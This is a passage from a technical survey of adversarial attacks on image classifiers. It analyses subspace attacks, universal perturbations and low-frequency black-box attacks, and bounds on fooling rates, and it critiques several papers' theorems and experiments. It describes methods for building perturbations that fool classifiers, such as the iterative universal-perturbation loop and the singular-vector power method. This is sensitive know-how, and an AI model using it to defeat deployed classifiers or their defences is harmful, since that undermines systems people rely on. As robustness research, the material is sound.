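Dohmatob and colleagues restate the result in a form that also applies to nonlinear classifiers. They call a subspace V viable for given α and δ if its alignment with the gradient is at least α on all but a fraction δ of the positive inputs. If V is random, this fraction is averaged over draws. They prove that a random subspace is viable with α = √(k/d) − t and δ = 2exp(−t²d/2). The lemma holds for any classifier that has a gradient, because V is drawn independently of the classifier and so has the same chance of poor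 alignment at every input. Deriving a fooling rate from the alignment requires further assumptions if the classifier is curved.

### Where the guarantee is empty

The guaranteed alignment is positive only if t is less than √(k/d). For k = 1, this means t²d is less than 1, so the failure term is always above 2exp(−1/2), or 1.21. That bound is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. The failure term is always above 0.74 for k = 2 and above 0.45 for k = 3. The proof in the preprint by Dohmatob and colleagues leaves out the factor of 2, but even then the failure term for k = 1 is always above 0.61.

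The next table shows the alignment that an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of reaching, as a percentage of √(k/d), when k is much smaller than d. The last column gives the true value.

| k | Dohmatob and colleagues | Fawzi and colleagues | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3% | 6% |
| 3 | None | 22% | 34% |
| 8 | 4% | 42% | 58% |
| 30 | 50% | 63% | 79% |
| 100 | 73% | 81% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 94% | 96% |

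The older theorem is better for every k, and much better when k is small. The simpler formula is good enough for subspaces with hundreds of dimensions, but it gives no information about a single random vector used as a universal perturbation.

The same problem affects the ball. In Dohmatob and colleagues' derivation of Guo's result, if the ball has radius R and the budget is at most αR, the average fooling rate is at least the share of outside inputs with a margin of at most αε/2, minus δ. In the earlier example, with R = 100, d = 10,000 and k = 10, the typical alignment is 0.032, so the largest budget covered is 3.2 and the largest margin is 0.05. This agrees with the direct calculation, which gave about 6 per cent of the outside inputs. But for k = 10, every choice of t makes δ larger than the share of inputs covered, so the lower bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

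Dohmatob and colleagues also attacked three trained networks in random subspaces: a LeNet that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 8s, an adversarially trained LeNet, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The measured fooling rates were always above the bounds. To calculate the bounds, they assumed that the gradient stays constant at any distance from the input, which they had not proved for fully trained networks.

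### Other ways of measuring the budget

The square-root rule is for Euclidean length. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, extended it to other norms. The p-norm of a perturbation is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its entries, ignoring signs. Euclidean length is the case p = 2, and the maximum norm is the limit as p grows, written p = ∞. They found that an attack's success depends on the budget and the dimension only through the combination

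ε · (k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For p = 2, q is also 2, which gives the square-root rule. For the maximum norm, q = 1, so success depends on εk/d.

The formula follows from a linear classifier. If the attacker may change k coordinates, the largest shift in the output is ε times the q-norm of their weights. When the coordinates are chosen at random, the q-th powers of their weights add up, on average, to k/d of the total for all d weights. Taking the q-th root gives the factor (k/d)^(1/q).

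An attacker limited to a hundredth of the colour values needs a perturbation with 100 times the maximum norm but only 10 times the Euclidean length. These figures are consistent because changing a hundredth as many values by 100 times as much makes the whole perturbation 10 times as long. For images, such an increase in the maximum norm can be impossible, since a limit of 4/255 would have to become 400/255, more than the full range from black to white.

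### The test on three networks

Godfrey and colleagues tested the formula on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet. For each picture they drew a new random subspace and ran a white-box attack of 16 gradient steps inside it. They tried 32 budgets and 32 dimensions on the two smaller datasets, and 8 of each on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They counted any wrong answer as a success, so the ResNet50, which was about 73 per cent accurate, counted as fooled on about 27 per cent of unaltered pictures.

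They had to adjust the attack's step size because, with some standard settings, the perturbation never reached the full size the budget allowed. This would have made the budget look less useful than it was.

For both the Euclidean and maximum norms, plotting attack success against the budget gave a separate curve for each subspace dimension. Multiplying each budget by (k/d)^(1/q) made the curves almost coincide on all three networks. An unrestricted attack's success rates across budgets therefore predict fairly well how the same attack will do in a random subspace.

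They also report that success falls substantially only when k drops below about 10 per cent of d. The formula itself contains no such threshold, so the figure must depend on the budgets they tried. The Gaussian half-space with d = 10,000 shows how:

| Euclidean budget | k = d | k = d/10 | k = d/100 | k = d/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 99.8% | 68% | 25% |
| 1 | 68% | 25% | 8% | 3% |

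An attacker with a large perturbation budget can lose 90 per cent of the dimensions with little effect on the attack, but when the budget is small, losing even a few dimensions noticeably weakens it. A defender should not conclude that an attacker with access to less than a tenth of the inputs is harmless.

The formula is less accurate for p = 1, where the budget limits the total change. Here 1/q is zero, so the formula implies that a restricted attacker needs no larger budget than an unrestricted one. But the best such attack against a linear classifier uses the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight, which a random subset will probably miss. Godfrey and colleagues therefore compared the expected largest weight among k coordinates with that among all d, assuming normally distributed weights. For MNIST and k = 8, this implies that the attacker needs about twice the unrestricted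 budget. The correction improved the fit at the lowest dimensions but overcorrected at somewhat higher ones.

The results for p = 1 may reflect a flaw in the attack itself. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, success sometimes fell as the budget rose, which can't happen if the attacker finds the best perturbation. A version that changed one coordinate per step failed on ImageNet, perhaps because 16 steps can change at most 16 of the 150,528 coordinates.

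Most of the subspaces in these experiments consisted of random coordinates. The researchers also tried uniformly random subspaces, but only on MNIST with Euclidean length, and the results were similar. For random coordinates, the average of α² is still k/d, but the alignment is reliably close to √(k/d) only if the gradient is spread over many coordinates. If the whole gradient were concentrated in one coordinate, a random 1% of the coordinates would have an alignment of 1 in one draw out of 100 and 0 in the rest. The good fit therefore suggests that the networks' gradients are spread over many coordinates.

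### Evidence for local linearity

Godfrey and colleagues see their results as support for Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's explanation that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly over short distances. The results would have counted against this explanation if the boundaries had curved like the ball in the earlier example. Attacks with small k would then have failed on most inputs at any budget. The curves for different k would have leveled off at different heights, so rescaling the budget could not have made them coincide.

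But the formula describes only how the required budget grows as the subspace shrinks. A linear classifier would follow it whether its margins were large or small, so the formula doesn't explain why trained networks have such small margins.

The comparison with concentration of measure is less conclusive. Godfrey and colleagues read the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues as implying that success depends on ε · k^(1/2 − 1/min(2, p)). For the Euclidean and maximum norms the exponent is zero, so the dimension k would make no difference at a fixed budget ε, but in the experiments it made a large difference. They do not conclude that the results contradict the theorem, because it comes from a chain of inequalities meant to prove that adversarial examples exist, not to estimate how often an attack succeeds. The success rate can rise with k even if the theorem's lower bound stays the same.

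Godfrey and colleagues go too far when they suggest that attacking within k dimensions of a larger input is effectively the same as attacking a k-dimensional input without restriction. If the two were equivalent, the Euclidean length needed for an attack would shrink by a factor of 6.25 when going from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained separate networks at each resolution, the length grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6 for the most robust networks. The rule applies to different subspaces for one fixed network, whereas training on larger pictures produces a different network with different gradients. The attacks in that study were unrestricted, so they don't test the square-root rule on the newer network designs it used.

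### Subspaces that do better than random ones

Several of the attacks described earlier do much better than the rule predicts for a random subspace of the same size. In the white-box test by Guo, Frank and Weinberger, restricting the attack to 2,352 low-frequency dimensions made the perturbations 1.6 times as long, whereas the rule predicts 8 times for a random subspace of that size. This comparison assumes that the attack came about equally close to the shortest possible perturbation with and without the restriction, but that assumption would have to be very wrong to account for the difference.

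In QEBA, the label-only attack by Li and colleagues, subspaces with a sixteenth of the dimensions reached an alignment of 0.5, while a random subspace of that size would reach 0.25. The reference gradients that Yan and colleagues used also did better than random directions.

SimBA is harder to judge because the pictures' margins are known only roughly. It changed at most 1,665 random coordinates on average, and for a random subspace of that size the rule gives a budget of at least 9.5 times the margin. Its average perturbation length of 3.98 would therefore fit the rule if the margins were typically about 0.4 or less. The unrestricted white-box attack by Guo, Frank and Weinberger used a typical length of 2.0, but this is only an upper limit on the margins, since the attack may not have found the shortest perturbations. SimBA may therefore have succeeded because the margins were very small,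 even if its directions were not unusually good.

Small margins would help a random subspace as much as a low-frequency one, so they can't explain the advantage of low frequencies. To match the low-frequency subspace's estimated alignment of 0.63, a random subspace would need roughly 59,000 dimensions, 25 times as many as the low-frequency subspace has. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that carefully chosen subspaces can beat their random ones. Such subspaces exist when the gradients at many different inputs share directions.

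## Directions that many inputs share

A fixed subspace can beat a random one of the same dimension only if different inputs share some structure, either in their gradients or in how the decision boundary curves near them. Universal perturbations are the most direct evidence that they do.

### One vector for most photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such vectors with a simple loop. They started from a vector of zeros and went through a set of training photographs, doing the following for each:

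1. Add the current vector to the photograph. If the label changes, move on to the next photograph.
2. Otherwise, find the shortest extra perturbation that changes the label, and add it to the vector.
3. If the vector is now larger than the budget allows, replace it with the nearest vector that fits.

They repeated the passes until the vector fooled a large enough share of the set.

Using 10,000 training photographs, they computed vectors for six ImageNet networks and tested them on 50,000 new photographs. A vector that changed no colour value by more than 10 steps out of 255 altered the label of 78 to 94 per cent of them, depending on the network. With a Euclidean budget of 7.8, about 4 per cent of the length of a typical photograph, the range was 82 to 90 per cent. (These rates count label changes among all photographs, whereas FR(V; ε) covers a single decision region.)

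For most photographs, the shortest perturbation that works is about 0.2 long, while one in a random direction has to be about 78 long. So the universal vector is roughly 40 times as long as a perturbation made for one photograph, but a tenth as long as the random noise needed. If the boundaries were flat, the cosine of the angle between the universal vector and the best direction for each photograph would need to be only about 1/40, compared with typically about 1/388 for a random vector. A slight alignment is therefore enough, as long as it is consistent across photographs.

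Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for shared directions in CaffeNet, one of the six networks. They computed the shortest perturbation that fooled the network on each of many photographs, rescaled these perturbations to length 1, and found the main directions in the collection. A few directions accounted for much more of the collection than they would if the vectors were random. They then drew a random vector of length 7.8 from the span of the top 100 directions. It fooled the network on 38 per cent of new photographs, compared with 10 per cent for random vectors of the same length from the full space.

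The vectors also fooled networks other than the one they were computed for, at rates of 39 to 74 per cent. Training on perturbed photographs helped only a little. After five more passes through a training set in which about half the photographs had one of ten universal vectors added, a newly computed vector still fooled the network 76 per cent of the time, down from 94. Repeating the procedure did not reduce this rate further.

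Most of the fooled photographs ended up with one of a few dominant labels. A linear classifier with many labels would behave the same way. Adding a long enough vector to any input raises one label's score above all the others, so every input gets that label. With 1,000 equally common labels, a single vector could fool 99.9 per cent of inputs.

### Singular vectors of a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found universal vectors from far fewer photographs by attacking a hidden layer, an intermediate stage of the network's computation. They looked for the vector that most changes the layer's output over a small batch of photographs. The Jacobian describes the effect of small changes. It is a table of how fast each of the layer's outputs changes with each colour value.

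Storing the Jacobian of a whole batch would take about 30 terabytes of memory, so they used the power method, which only requires multiplying vectors by the Jacobian and its transpose. They multiplied a starting vector by the Jacobian to get the change in the hidden layer, multiplied that change by the transpose to get a picture-sized vector, rescaled the result, and repeated. Each round strengthens the directions that the layer amplifies most, and the result is a singular vector of the Jacobian. To limit the perturbation's size in the maximum norm, they used a version that keeps only the sign of each entry at the end of every round. With a single photograph and a single output, this version reduces to the step along the signs of the gradient that Goodfellow and colleagues used.

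With 64 photographs and a limit of 10 steps out of 255, their best vectors fooled ResNet50 on 44 per cent of 50,000 photographs, VGG-16 on 52 per cent and VGG-19 on 60 per cent. Measuring the change in the layer with a different norm raised the VGG-19 figure to about 63 per cent. Using 16 photographs was enough for 56 per cent. The earlier loop reached only about 20 per cent with 128 photographs, but 78 per cent with 10,000 on the same network.

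The VGG-19 vector fooled VGG-16 and ResNet50 more often than the vectors made for those networks did. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the vectors, which look like patterns of edges, disrupt the edge detection that different networks all learn in their early layers. Layers close to the input generally gave better vectors, but how much a layer amplified its vector was a poor guide to how often that vector fooled the network. In VGG-19, the layer with the best vector amplified it about a quarter as much as another layer amplified its own, which had a fooling rate of only 52 per cent. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends the method to perturbations that change only a limited number of values.

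### Flat boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) offered two explanations for universal vectors in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, a year after the first such vectors appeared. Both explanations assume, for simplicity, that every input is at distance 1 from the decision boundary.

In the flat model, the boundary near each input is flat, and the directions perpendicular to it almost lie in a shared subspace of dimension m. More precisely, the projection of each of these directions onto the subspace has length at least 1 − ξ. The theorem then guarantees a vector v of length at most

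√(em) / (δ(1 − ξ)), where e ≈ 2.718,

such that v or −v changes the label on all but a share δ of inputs.

The proof draws v at random from the subspace. For any given input, v is unlikely to be almost parallel to the boundary, so adding v or −v moves the input across it with probability at least 1 − δ. Averaged over the draws, v or −v therefore fools the classifier on at least a 1 − δ share of inputs, so at least one v must reach that share.

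For m = 100, ξ = 0 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a length of 165, but a direct calculation shows that a random vector of length 80 is enough. A linear classifier with L labels always satisfies the condition with m = L − 1, because each boundary is perpendicular to the difference between two labels' weights.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues consider this only a partial explanation for deep networks, where m is typically larger than the number of labels. With m = 1,000, a random vector would have to be about 250 times as long as the distance to the boundary, but the universal vectors for ImageNet were only about 40 times as long. The loop chooses its vector instead of drawing it at random, which could explain some of the difference.

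### Curved boundaries

In the curved model, the boundary curves towards the input, as it does inside a ball, so moving perpendicular to the gradient is enough to cross it. If the boundaries near many inputs curve this way along the same directions, a single vector in those directions, or its negative, can cause all of these inputs to be misclassified, even if their gradients are unrelated.

The theorem assumes a subspace of dimension m in which the boundary near almost every input curves towards the input by at least κ along all but a share β of directions. A larger κ means a sharper bend. There is then a single vector of length at most

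√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

that changes the label on all but a share δ + β of inputs. For κ = 0.01, m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the length is at most 34.5 times the distance to the boundary. As in the flat case, the proof draws the vector at random, so the theorem also suggests an attack.

To test the theorem, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of LeNet's boundary near 100 CIFAR-10 training pictures and took the subspace spanned by the directions in which it was highest on average. On 1,000 new pictures, the boundary still curved towards the input along most directions in that subspace, provided m was small. Random vectors from the subspace fooled the network on nearly 85 per cent of new pictures, at a fifth of the length random noise would need. The original loop needed at least 2,000 training pictures for a similar result.

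The 85 per cent rate alone doesn't prove that curvature is responsible, because a long enough vector could fool a linear classifier with ten equally common labels 90 per cent of the time. Better evidence against a flat explanation is that random vectors of the same length from the span of the gradient directions had much lower fooling rates, but this comparison covered only LeNet, a small network. For ImageNet networks, the evidence consists of two-dimensional slices in which the boundary curves sharply along a universal vector and is nearly flat along random ones.

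These findings are compatible with the nearly flat boundaries that Fawzi and colleagues inferred from the square-root rule, partly from tests on the same kind of network. The boundary is flat along most directions, so a random subspace contains very little of the few along which it curves.

Training on ten universal vectors helped little because an attacker can draw a different one from the curved subspace. LeNet and another CIFAR-10 network shared some of this subspace's directions, which would help universal vectors transfer between networks.

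### What the gradient covariance guarantees

Dohmatob and colleagues prove a guarantee for shared gradients without assuming anything about curvature. Let η be the gradient at an input, rescaled to length 1. The average of ηηᵀ over the inputs in the positive region is a d × d matrix with perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is the average squared component of η along its eigenvector, so the eigenvalues add up to 1. The k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the k-dimensional subspace V that has the highest average squared alignment with η. This average is s, the sum of those k eigenvalues.

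The rest of the proof is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average. If Z is the alignment at an input, 1 − Z² is never negative, and its average is 1 − s. Wherever the alignment is below α, 1 − Z² is above 1 − α². The share of inputs where this happens can't exceed

(1 − s) / (1 − α²),

since otherwise these inputs alone would push the average above 1 − s. V is therefore viable with alignment α and this share of exceptions.

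For s = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the share is 0.1/0.75, or about 13 per cent. This result can't be improved without further assumptions, because if the alignment is 1 on 86.7 per cent of inputs and just under 0.5 on the other 13.3 per cent, the average of its square is almost exactly 0.9. By comparison, a random subspace needs 90 per cent of all dimensions to reach s = 0.9.

The theorem is useful only when V captures most of the gradient, because its upper bound on the share of exceptions is never below 1 − s. Suppose a universal vector has a cosine of 1/40 with the gradient at every photograph. The average squared alignment with the line along that vector is then 1/1,600. If no other line does better, the theorem allows more than 99.9 per cent of photographs to be exceptions for any useful α, although there are none at α = 1/40. So the theorem doesn't explain the universal vectors for ImageNet,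 where the shared component may be very small.

Dohmatob and colleagues computed the gradients of 1,000 examples for a LeNet that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 8s. The largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and they conclude from the theorem that its eigenvector spans a viable subspace. But the theorem's guarantee depends on the eigenvalue's absolute size, not its size relative to the others. With d = 784, an eigenvalue of 0.05 is 39 times the average, yet it guarantees a useful alignment on at most 5 per cent of inputs. Their attack is better evidence, because the fooling rate along the top eigenvector rose quickly with the budget and stayed above their calculated bounds.

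They also present the theorem as a justification for the two earlier methods of finding universal vectors, but it fits those methods only loosely. Khrulkov and Oseledets used the Jacobians of hidden layers, not the gradient of the output. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got their 38 per cent with a random vector from the subspace, whereas the fooling rate assumes the best vector for each input.

### Why a good line may not give a good vector

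The guarantee applies to an attacker who adapts the sign and size of the perturbation to each input, so it doesn't ensure a good universal perturbation, even when V is a line. The matrix ηηᵀ is the same for η and −η, so it doesn't distinguish their signs. If half the inputs have gradient direction u and the other half −u, the line along u has s = 1 and perfect alignment everywhere. But with flat boundaries, any fixed vector along that line lowers the output on half the inputs and raises it on the other half.

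A similar guarantee for a fixed vector follows from the average of η itself. If this average has length c, the cosine between η and the average direction is c on average. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, Markov's inequality implies that the cosine is at least a on all but at most a share (1 − c)/(1 − a) of inputs. For c = 0.9 and a = 0.5, that share is 20 per cent.

In their experiments, Dohmatob and colleagues subtracted the average gradient direction before computing the matrix, although their proof does not subtract it. The theorem still holds because the subtraction can only lower s, but the subtraction also removes the part of the gradients that helps a fixed vector. For a linear classifier, where all the gradients are the same, it leaves a matrix of zeros, which can't be used to find the one direction that works everywhere.

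### Few dimensions at one input, many across inputs

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, from April 2026, claims to prove that adversarial perturbations are "low-rank", meaning they lie in a subspace of few dimensions. The argument treats each input separately. If a network with C labels is nearly linear around an input, the shortest successful perturbation points along the difference between the gradients of two labels' scores. It therefore lies in the span of the C score gradients, which has dimension at most C. For ImageNet, that is at most 1,000 dimensions in an input space of 150,528.

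The argument is correct for a linear approximation, but the span is different at every input. A classifier whose negative region is a ball has only two labels, so the argument gives a subspace of at most two dimensions at each input. But the gradients point out from the centre in every direction, so most of them have only a small component in any fixed low-dimensional subspace. In the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions, a fixed 10-dimensional subspace had an alignment of only 0.03.

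The same problem arises within a single attack that takes many steps, because each step lies in the span of the score gradients at the current picture, and that span can change as the picture does. An attacker who doesn't know the gradients can't use the result anyway, since those gradients define the subspace.

The same paper's measurements use "rank" in another sense. They treat each colour channel as a matrix of pixels and compare its singular values before and after an attack. On ImageNet, about 70 per cent of the relative changes in these values were close to zero. Keeping only the top fifth of the singular values and vectors raised the median perturbation length from 2.27 to 2.44. But pictures with low matrix rank don't have to share a low-dimensional subspace. For example, a change to a single pixel is a matrix of rank 1, yet the single-pixel changes together span the whole space.

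### Subspaces that carry over between networks

The attacks in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* are better evidence for shared directions than the paper's proof is. The attacker computes the gradients of a reference network, DenseNet-121, on up to 9,000 auxiliary pictures. The attacker then trains an autoencoder on those gradients, giving extra weight to the parts of each picture that matter most to the network's decision. Existing black-box attacks then draw their random vectors from the decoder's outputs instead of the full space.

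Adding this step to HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, reduced the median perturbation length over 100 pictures per network as follows. The first three rows are for untargeted attacks. All four networks were pretrained on ImageNet.

| Network attacked | Original attack | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 1.63 | 1.07 |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 2.64 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-34, car models | 2.94 | 2.51 |
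| ResNet-50, bird species, chosen label | 9.14 | 3.64 |

The last three networks could have inherited directions from their ImageNet training, so the researchers also attacked a bird classifier trained from scratch. The median length fell from 1.81 to about 0.6 with auxiliary pictures from ImageNet, and to about 0.75 with photographs of human faces. A bird classifier and a network responding to faces evidently share useful search directions. But the gain was small for the car classifier, which suggests the overlap varies a lot.

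The theorems require the shared directions to form a linear subspace, and these results don't show that they do. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with the main linear components of the same gradients, the attack did about as well as the original version. But they kept 9,024 components, and 9,000 gradients span at most 9,000 dimensions, so they hardly narrowed the search to the directions that many gradients share. A test with the leading 100 or 1,000 components would be more informative.

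### Seven directions for each digit

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (August 2026) tests a different kind of subspace by removing it from successful perturbations. Johnson and Rim use a convolutional network that classifies 99.48 per cent of MNIST test digits correctly. At several stages, the network applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For each stage, they subtract the numbers before the ReLU from those after it and multiply the result back through the earlier layers' transposed weights. They get seven directions in the 784-dimensional space of pictures this way, without computing a gradient.

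AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, fooled the network on 28.01 per cent of the digits with perturbations limited to 10 per cent of each picture's length. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay in the seven directions lowered the success rate to 9.20 per cent. Removing seven random dimensions lowered it only to 25.42 per cent.

Johnson and Rim conclude that the seven directions contain much of the adversarial perturbations. The drop in success may overstate this share, because a perturbation that only just crosses the boundary fails after losing a small part of its effect. Based on their results for smaller budgets, a success rate of 9.20 per cent corresponds to an ordinary attack with a budget of about 6.8 per cent of the picture's length, so removing the seven directions weakened the perturbations by roughly a third. If the network is nearly linear over these distances, the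 alignment is about 0.57, which is still six times the typical alignment of a random seven-dimensional subspace.

The seven directions are much less impressive as attacks. Johnson and Rim moved each picture along one direction at a time, by up to 30 per cent of the picture's length, and fooled the network on 7.79 per cent of the digits. Random vectors fooled it on 1.88 per cent.

The seven directions depend on which units are active, so they change from one digit to the next. The experiment supports the idea that only a few dimensions of a perturbation matter at each input, but it doesn't identify a subspace that an attacker could choose in advance. Johnson and Rim make no claim about larger images.

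### Do classifiers need these directions?

A defender who knew the shared directions could try to make the network ignore them. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, argue that ignoring them would make the network less accurate, because networks use the same directions to classify ordinary pictures.

Repeating the curvature measurements separately for each label showed that shifting a picture along the directions in which the boundary curves most sharply towards it pushed it into that label. In one CIFAR-10 network, adding a faint pattern of diamond stripes made the network classify pictures of almost anything as "frog". Directions with the opposite curvature pushed pictures out of the label, and flat directions had almost no effect.

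Jetley and colleagues then kept only the pictures' components in a chosen subspace. In many cases, a fairly small number of curved directions let the networks classify nearly as well as before, while the same number of flat directions was much less useful. The subspaces that preserved accuracy also contained most of the length of ordinary adversarial perturbations. The main directions among many pictures' shortest perturbations gave similar results, so the useful subspace could be found without measuring curvature.

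To test a practical defence, they shrank 227-pixel-wide ImageNet photographs and enlarged them again before classifying them with AlexNet. The perturbations were the shortest ones that fooled the unprotected network, multiplied by 1, 3 or 10.

| Width after shrinking | Accuracy | Fooled, original length | Fooled, 3 times | Fooled, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no change) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
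| 200 | 55.8% | 32.8% | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 77.9% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 88.3% |

The defence seems to work against perturbations of the original length, but making them 10 times longer largely defeats it. Even then, they are only about 2 per cent as long as the photographs. These perturbations weren't designed for the defended network. Jetley and colleagues report that an attack designed for the smaller pictures worked with shorter perturbations.

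This is good evidence that networks are vulnerable along directions they need, but it doesn't show that they need every exploitable direction. Pfrommer and colleagues discarded CIFAR-10 components that were also exploitable, and accuracy fell only slightly. A defender can safely remove directions like these, but an attacker can still use the ones that remain.

### Why low frequencies help an attacker

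Low frequencies are the best-known subspace that an attacker can choose without seeing the network's gradients. The results for the low-frequency attacks showed that searching this subspace can greatly reduce the number of queries, even though ordinary networks seem to be less sensitive to low frequencies than to other frequencies.

Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how networks respond to noise at each frequency. Their normally trained network was not robust at any frequency, except perhaps the lowest. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) summarizes this and related work as showing that normally trained networks are most sensitive to noise at all but low frequencies, while adversarially trained ones are sensitive to low-frequency noise.

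Low frequencies can still be the best place for an attacker to search, because they can contain more of the gradient per dimension. According to Li and colleagues' formula, searching a subspace raises the limit on the accuracy of the attacker's gradient estimate whenever the subspace's share of the gradient's squared length, α², is greater than its share of the dimensions, k/d. With an estimated alignment α of 0.63, the subspace of 2,352 low-frequency dimensions would contain about 40 per cent of the gradient's squared length in 1.6 per cent of the dimensions. If the attacker uses 100 random vectors per step, searching only this subspace raises the limit on the cosine between the estimated and true gradients from 0.026 to 0.13. The other frequencies together contain more of the gradient, but it is spread over 148,176 dimensions.

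Yin and colleagues also found that the perturbations for their normally trained network were spread evenly over all frequencies, which is harder to reconcile with this explanation. If the gradient were spread the same way, 1.6 per cent of the dimensions would contain 1.6 per cent of its squared length, and low frequencies would be no better than a random subspace. The results may differ because the networks or the kinds of image differ. On CIFAR-10, for example, restricting SimBA to low frequencies gave no advantage.

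*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) reports that both white-box and black-box attackers mostly target high-frequency components, and that standard networks rely on these more than robust networks do. Yin and colleagues also found that a normally trained network's perturbations have more high-frequency content than photographs, which have very little, but they found no such excess for an adversarially trained network. Filtering out high frequencies therefore doesn't make a network robust, which helps explain how the low-frequency boundary attack got past JPEG compression.

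## Bounds on the fooling rate of curved classifiers

Good alignment with the gradient at the starting input is enough for an attacker if the boundary is flat. If it is curved, the gradient changes as the attacker moves, and the help it gives may run out before the boundary. Dohmatob and colleagues limit this change in two different ways and derive a lower bound on the fooling rate from each. Both bounds have the form

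FR(V; ε) ≥ (share of inputs with margin at most aε) − δ − γ,

where all shares are shares of the positive inputs. As before, δ is the share where the alignment with V is below α. The new term γ is the share where the gradient is shorter than some chosen length β. If V is random, the bound applies to the fooling rate averaged over draws. The multiplier a is the alignment, reduced to allow for curvature:

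| Assumption about the gradient | Multiplier a | Budgets covered |
|---|---|---|
| It never changes (linear classifier) | α | All |
| It changes by at most L per unit of distance | α/2 | Up to αβ/L |
| It changes by at most θ within a distance R | α − θ/β | Up to R |

Suppose 80 per cent of inputs have a small enough margin, 5 per cent have poor alignment and 3 per cent have a weak gradient. In the worst case for the attacker, the last two groups both fall within the 80 per cent and don't overlap, so the attack succeeds on at least 72 per cent of all inputs.

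### Gradients that change at a limited rate

The proof for the middle row of the table follows one input x and one straight path. Let p be the length of the gradient's projection onto V at x. The attacker moves a distance s within V, directly against that projection. At the start of the path, f falls at a rate of p per unit of distance. After a distance s, the gradient has changed by at most Ls, so f still falls at a rate of at least p − Ls. Adding up these rates along the path gives

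f(new input) ≤ f(x) − ps + Ls²/2.

The right-hand side is a parabola in s. Its lowest point is at s = p/L, where its value is f(x) − p²/(2L). If f(x) is at most p²/(2L), the parabola reaches zero, and it first does so at

s = 2f(x) / (p + √(p² − 2Lf(x))) ≤ 2f(x)/p.

Since f(x) is the margin times the gradient's length, and p is at least α times that length, the attacker needs to move at most 2/α times the margin. A budget of ε is therefore enough for every margin up to αε/2, provided the parabola reaches zero.

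The condition ε ≤ αβ/L keeps the attacker within the range where progress is guaranteed. Where the alignment is at least α and the gradient's norm is at least β, the parabola's lowest point is at a distance of at least αβ/L. The attacker is certain to make progress up to that distance, but the slope may reverse beyond it. A larger budget doesn't hurt the attacker, who can stop early, but the guarantee stops growing once it covers margins up to α²β/(2L).

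This limit makes small subspaces much less useful against a curved boundary than against a flat one. With a random subspace, α² is about k/d, so the largest margin covered is proportional to k. Halving k halves this margin, and no increase in the budget makes up for it, whereas against a linear classifier a budget 1.4 times as large is enough to compensate.

Setting L = 0 in this theorem does not quite recover the half-space result, which Dohmatob and colleagues describe as a special case, because the multiplier is α/2 instead of α. This loss is avoidable, since the same parabola shows that an attacker who uses the whole budget can overcome every margin up to αε − Lε²/(2β). That limit is αε for a linear classifier and falls to αε/2 only at the largest budget the theorem covers.

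### What the theorem gives for a ball

For the earlier ball of radius 100 in 10,000 dimensions, f(x) = ‖x‖²/2 − 5,000. The gradient at x is x, so L = 1 and β = 100. For an attacker who starts outside the ball and can move only within a 10-dimensional subspace, these values give the earlier limits of 3.2 for the budget and 0.05 for the margin.

For this classifier, the parabola is exact. An input of length 100.04 has f = 4.0 and typically p = 3.16. If the boundary were flat, the attacker would need to move 1.27 units. The true distance within V is 1.75, and the theorem's upper bound on it is 2.53. At a length of about 100.05, the parabola just touches zero, and from farther out the attacker can't reach the ball.

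The limit of 0.05 is therefore correct for a typical input, but the guaranteed fooling rate is far below the actual one. With the estimated δ, the bound guarantees nothing for k = 10. Even with the true distribution of alignments, the best choice of α guarantees a rate of only about 0.8 per cent, whereas the attacker succeeds on about 6 per cent of the outside inputs. The guarantee is this low because alignment varies a lot between inputs when there are so few dimensions, and the theorem counts every input with an alignment below α as a failure and treats every other input as having alignment exactly α.

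The bound is much better for larger subspaces. With k = 1,000 and a budget of 4.9, it guarantees a fooling rate of 66 per cent, and the true rate is about 95 per cent.

For an attacker trying to leave the ball, L and β are almost the same as before, so the guarantee barely changes. But the curvature now helps the attacker. With k = 10 and a budget of 3.2, the attacker can move about 17 per cent of the inputs inside the ball out of it, and with a large enough budget, all of them. The theorem doesn't capture this because L limits only how fast the gradient changes, and the proof assumes that every change hurts the attacker. The theorem therefore can't account for the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived from boundaries curving towards the input.

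The theorem is also weak for elongated regions, because it combines the worst values of curvature and gradient even if they occur in different places. For an ellipsoid whose half-axes range from 10 to 100, the most sharply curved directions determine L, and the directions with the weakest gradient determine β. Dohmatob and colleagues' formulas then give a largest budget of only α, compared with 10α for a ball of radius 10, which would fit inside the ellipsoid.

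### An upper bound for convex functions

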